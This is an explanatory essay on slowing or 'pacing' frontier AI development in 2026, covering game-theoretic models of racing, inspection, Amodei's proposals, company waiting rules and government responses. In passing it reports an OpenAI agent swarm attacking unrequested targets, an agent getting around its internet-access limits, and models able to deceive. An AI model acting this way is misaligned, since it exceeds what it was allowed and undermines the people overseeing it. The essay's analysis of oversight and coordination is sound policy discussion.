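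The main difficulty with reserving decisions for humans is that a signature doesn't prove anyone thought about the decision. Auditors could test this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and checking whether the official rejects it. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons among real X-rays to see whether staff notice. An official who approved every bad recommendation would not be exercising the judgement the law had reserved for her.

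The last limit applies to developers rather than to the minds they build. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause when they find them, while other developers pause similar work. This could be voluntary or required by law. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But developers might disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous, especially when one of their own models had failed the test.

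### The incentive to cheat

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares slowing AI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if both keep to a speed limit or both race, but if only one races, that developer takes 80. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 10% if both keep to the limit, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. Each payoff is the developer's share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, with A's payoff given first.

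| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| A races | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

A gains 15 by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 30 each, although each would have had 45 if neither had raced.

Inspection can change this. Suppose inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to start racing too, which leaves both with 30:

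expected payoff from cheating = 30*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 30*p*

This is less than 45 when *p* is above one half, so inspectors would have to catch more than half of the cheats before their lead became decisive. Inspectors would have very little time to do this if a short head start let a cheat do years' worth of research.

The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if one developer races and 60% if both do. A developer that races alone then gets 40, less than the 45 each gets if both keep the limit. If both race, each gets 20, and a developer that keeps the limit while the other races gets 10. A should therefore keep the limit if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Since neither developer gains by racing when it trusts the other to keep the limit, openness matters more than punishment.

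Openness can also do harm. Sandberg cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build a powerful AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and the danger rises if they know each other's progress. It might therefore be better for inspectors to publish whether each developer is complying with the limit, but not how advanced its models are.

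### From an open letter to a 14-day wait

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their warning that automated research might push AI's abilities beyond human understanding or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their request that the US government help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which in the terms of the game is a request to raise *p*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

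Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

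He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying any deal.

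Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says that six researchers from the evaluator METR have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the access falls short of what an employee gets, because companies still want to protect their trade secrets. That would matter a great deal, since every later step relies on someone being able to see inside the companies.

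Companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused more training in September after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei saying that no incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay had let staff move to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems.

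Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, doubted that research would slow but suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would protect people from misuse of the newest models. But developers could still use those models themselves, so their advantage over everyone else would grow.

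At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that an agency could extend the legal wait and that Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work. The exemption could become a loophole, because some safety work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model more useful for research.

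A 14-day wait would barely slow present research, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the company loses about a day and a half of work by waiting. The wait would matter much more if an AI system could build its own successor in a day. Without a limit, there could be hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

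Even four generations a year might be too many if each were much more capable than the last. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). METR reported in November that AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

### Governments that acted and governments that refused

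The American government intervened twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use parts of it. Officials used existing powers, which fits the tendency of fast change to strengthen the executive.

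New laws were much slower to appear. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged developers to negotiate their own pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The signatories said this should not replace government action, but admitted that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond. Amodei similarly argued in September that companies should set standards together because "passing laws can take time", as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

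President Trump refused to slow AI down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that were literally true, the loser's share in the game would be close to nothing and racing would be very hard to resist. Alberto also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to slow AI at home while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

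Even so, both governments agreed to talk. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November. Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share methods for testing models and would set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump is reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. A warning channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit the speed of digital minds in either country.

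The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, similarly lacks a speed limit. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which could all help to enforce such a limit. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk damage to its reputation but would not be fined.

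Congress may do more. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have called for a bill. Trump could veto it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a stricter bill, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

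### Who set the pace

These events give some support to the view that politics can keep up. Officials blocked or restricted powerful models within weeks, the White House had an accord within three weeks of Amodei's first essay, and two rival powers agreed to talks on a technology that most of their citizens had hardly heard of a few years earlier. Voters also had a say in the midterm elections, which, according to a view Stanton quotes, they used to show they were "unhappy about AI". They will have a new Congress two months after the vote.

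But companies chose the actual numbers. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models in a very competitive market. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier that month. It had also released two frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A developer that slows down alone is in the position of the player who gets 15 in the table, so it will tend to choose a delay that does it little harm.

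Companies have also tried to influence the law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, welcomed much of Amodei's second essay. But he pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should remain free to pass stronger rules and that he will make legislation one of his priorities. Whether Anthropic supports or opposes a strong bill would be better evidence of its position than either statement.

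A law would not necessarily put the public in charge. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one may only give companies "a stamp of approval". In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam says that Amodei's plan depends entirely on officials whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that it would let companies with large legal departments keep out competitors.

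Companies mostly set the pace of AI in 2026, and presidents and ministers occasionally slowed it down. Legislators mostly asked companies to slow themselves down or prepared to act later. This is roughly what one would expect if political decisions take years and new models take months, but the same happens in many industries whose products are not fast.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

Slowing AI down would let people die if faster progress would have saved them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If new medicines could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million preventable deaths. Slowing AI down would also delay economic growth, which matters most to people who are poor now.

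The benefit of waiting depends on how much danger it removes. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save six million lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who expects a cut of a whole percentage point will find the case for waiting overwhelming, while someone who expects no cut will think the delay only causes deaths by holding up new medicines. Those deaths may also number fewer than six million, because clinical trials would take as long as before and slower AI might delay the medicines by less than a year.

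Whether more time reduces danger depends on the kind of risk. Sandberg, following Bostrom, distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a transition risk, which comes from moving to a new condition. The possibility of nuclear war is a state risk. If advanced AI could help end it, every year of delay would add to the danger. Creating superintelligent AI is a transition risk, and more time to prepare makes it safer. Sandberg adds that extra time helps most when people learn from experience, and less when a problem needs foresight or a new idea.

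Amodei uses a similar argument to explain why he now favours a slowdown, which he thought made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

A country that slowed down alone might not get that year. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or chip restrictions held it back. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room for caution. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he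 also thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up and that developers can build it safely, so he might oppose a pause even if every country joined.

Amodei also hopes pacing would give society more time for public debate. The delays companies have adopted so far are too short for that. Six weeks is about a fifth of the time the EU took just to postpone part of its AI Act. A 90-day wait would be too short for a legislature to respond to a new model, though it might give evaluators time to find a fault and an agency with existing powers time to block the model. An extra year or two would be long enough to pass a law, if legislators started work before the developers were ready to continue.
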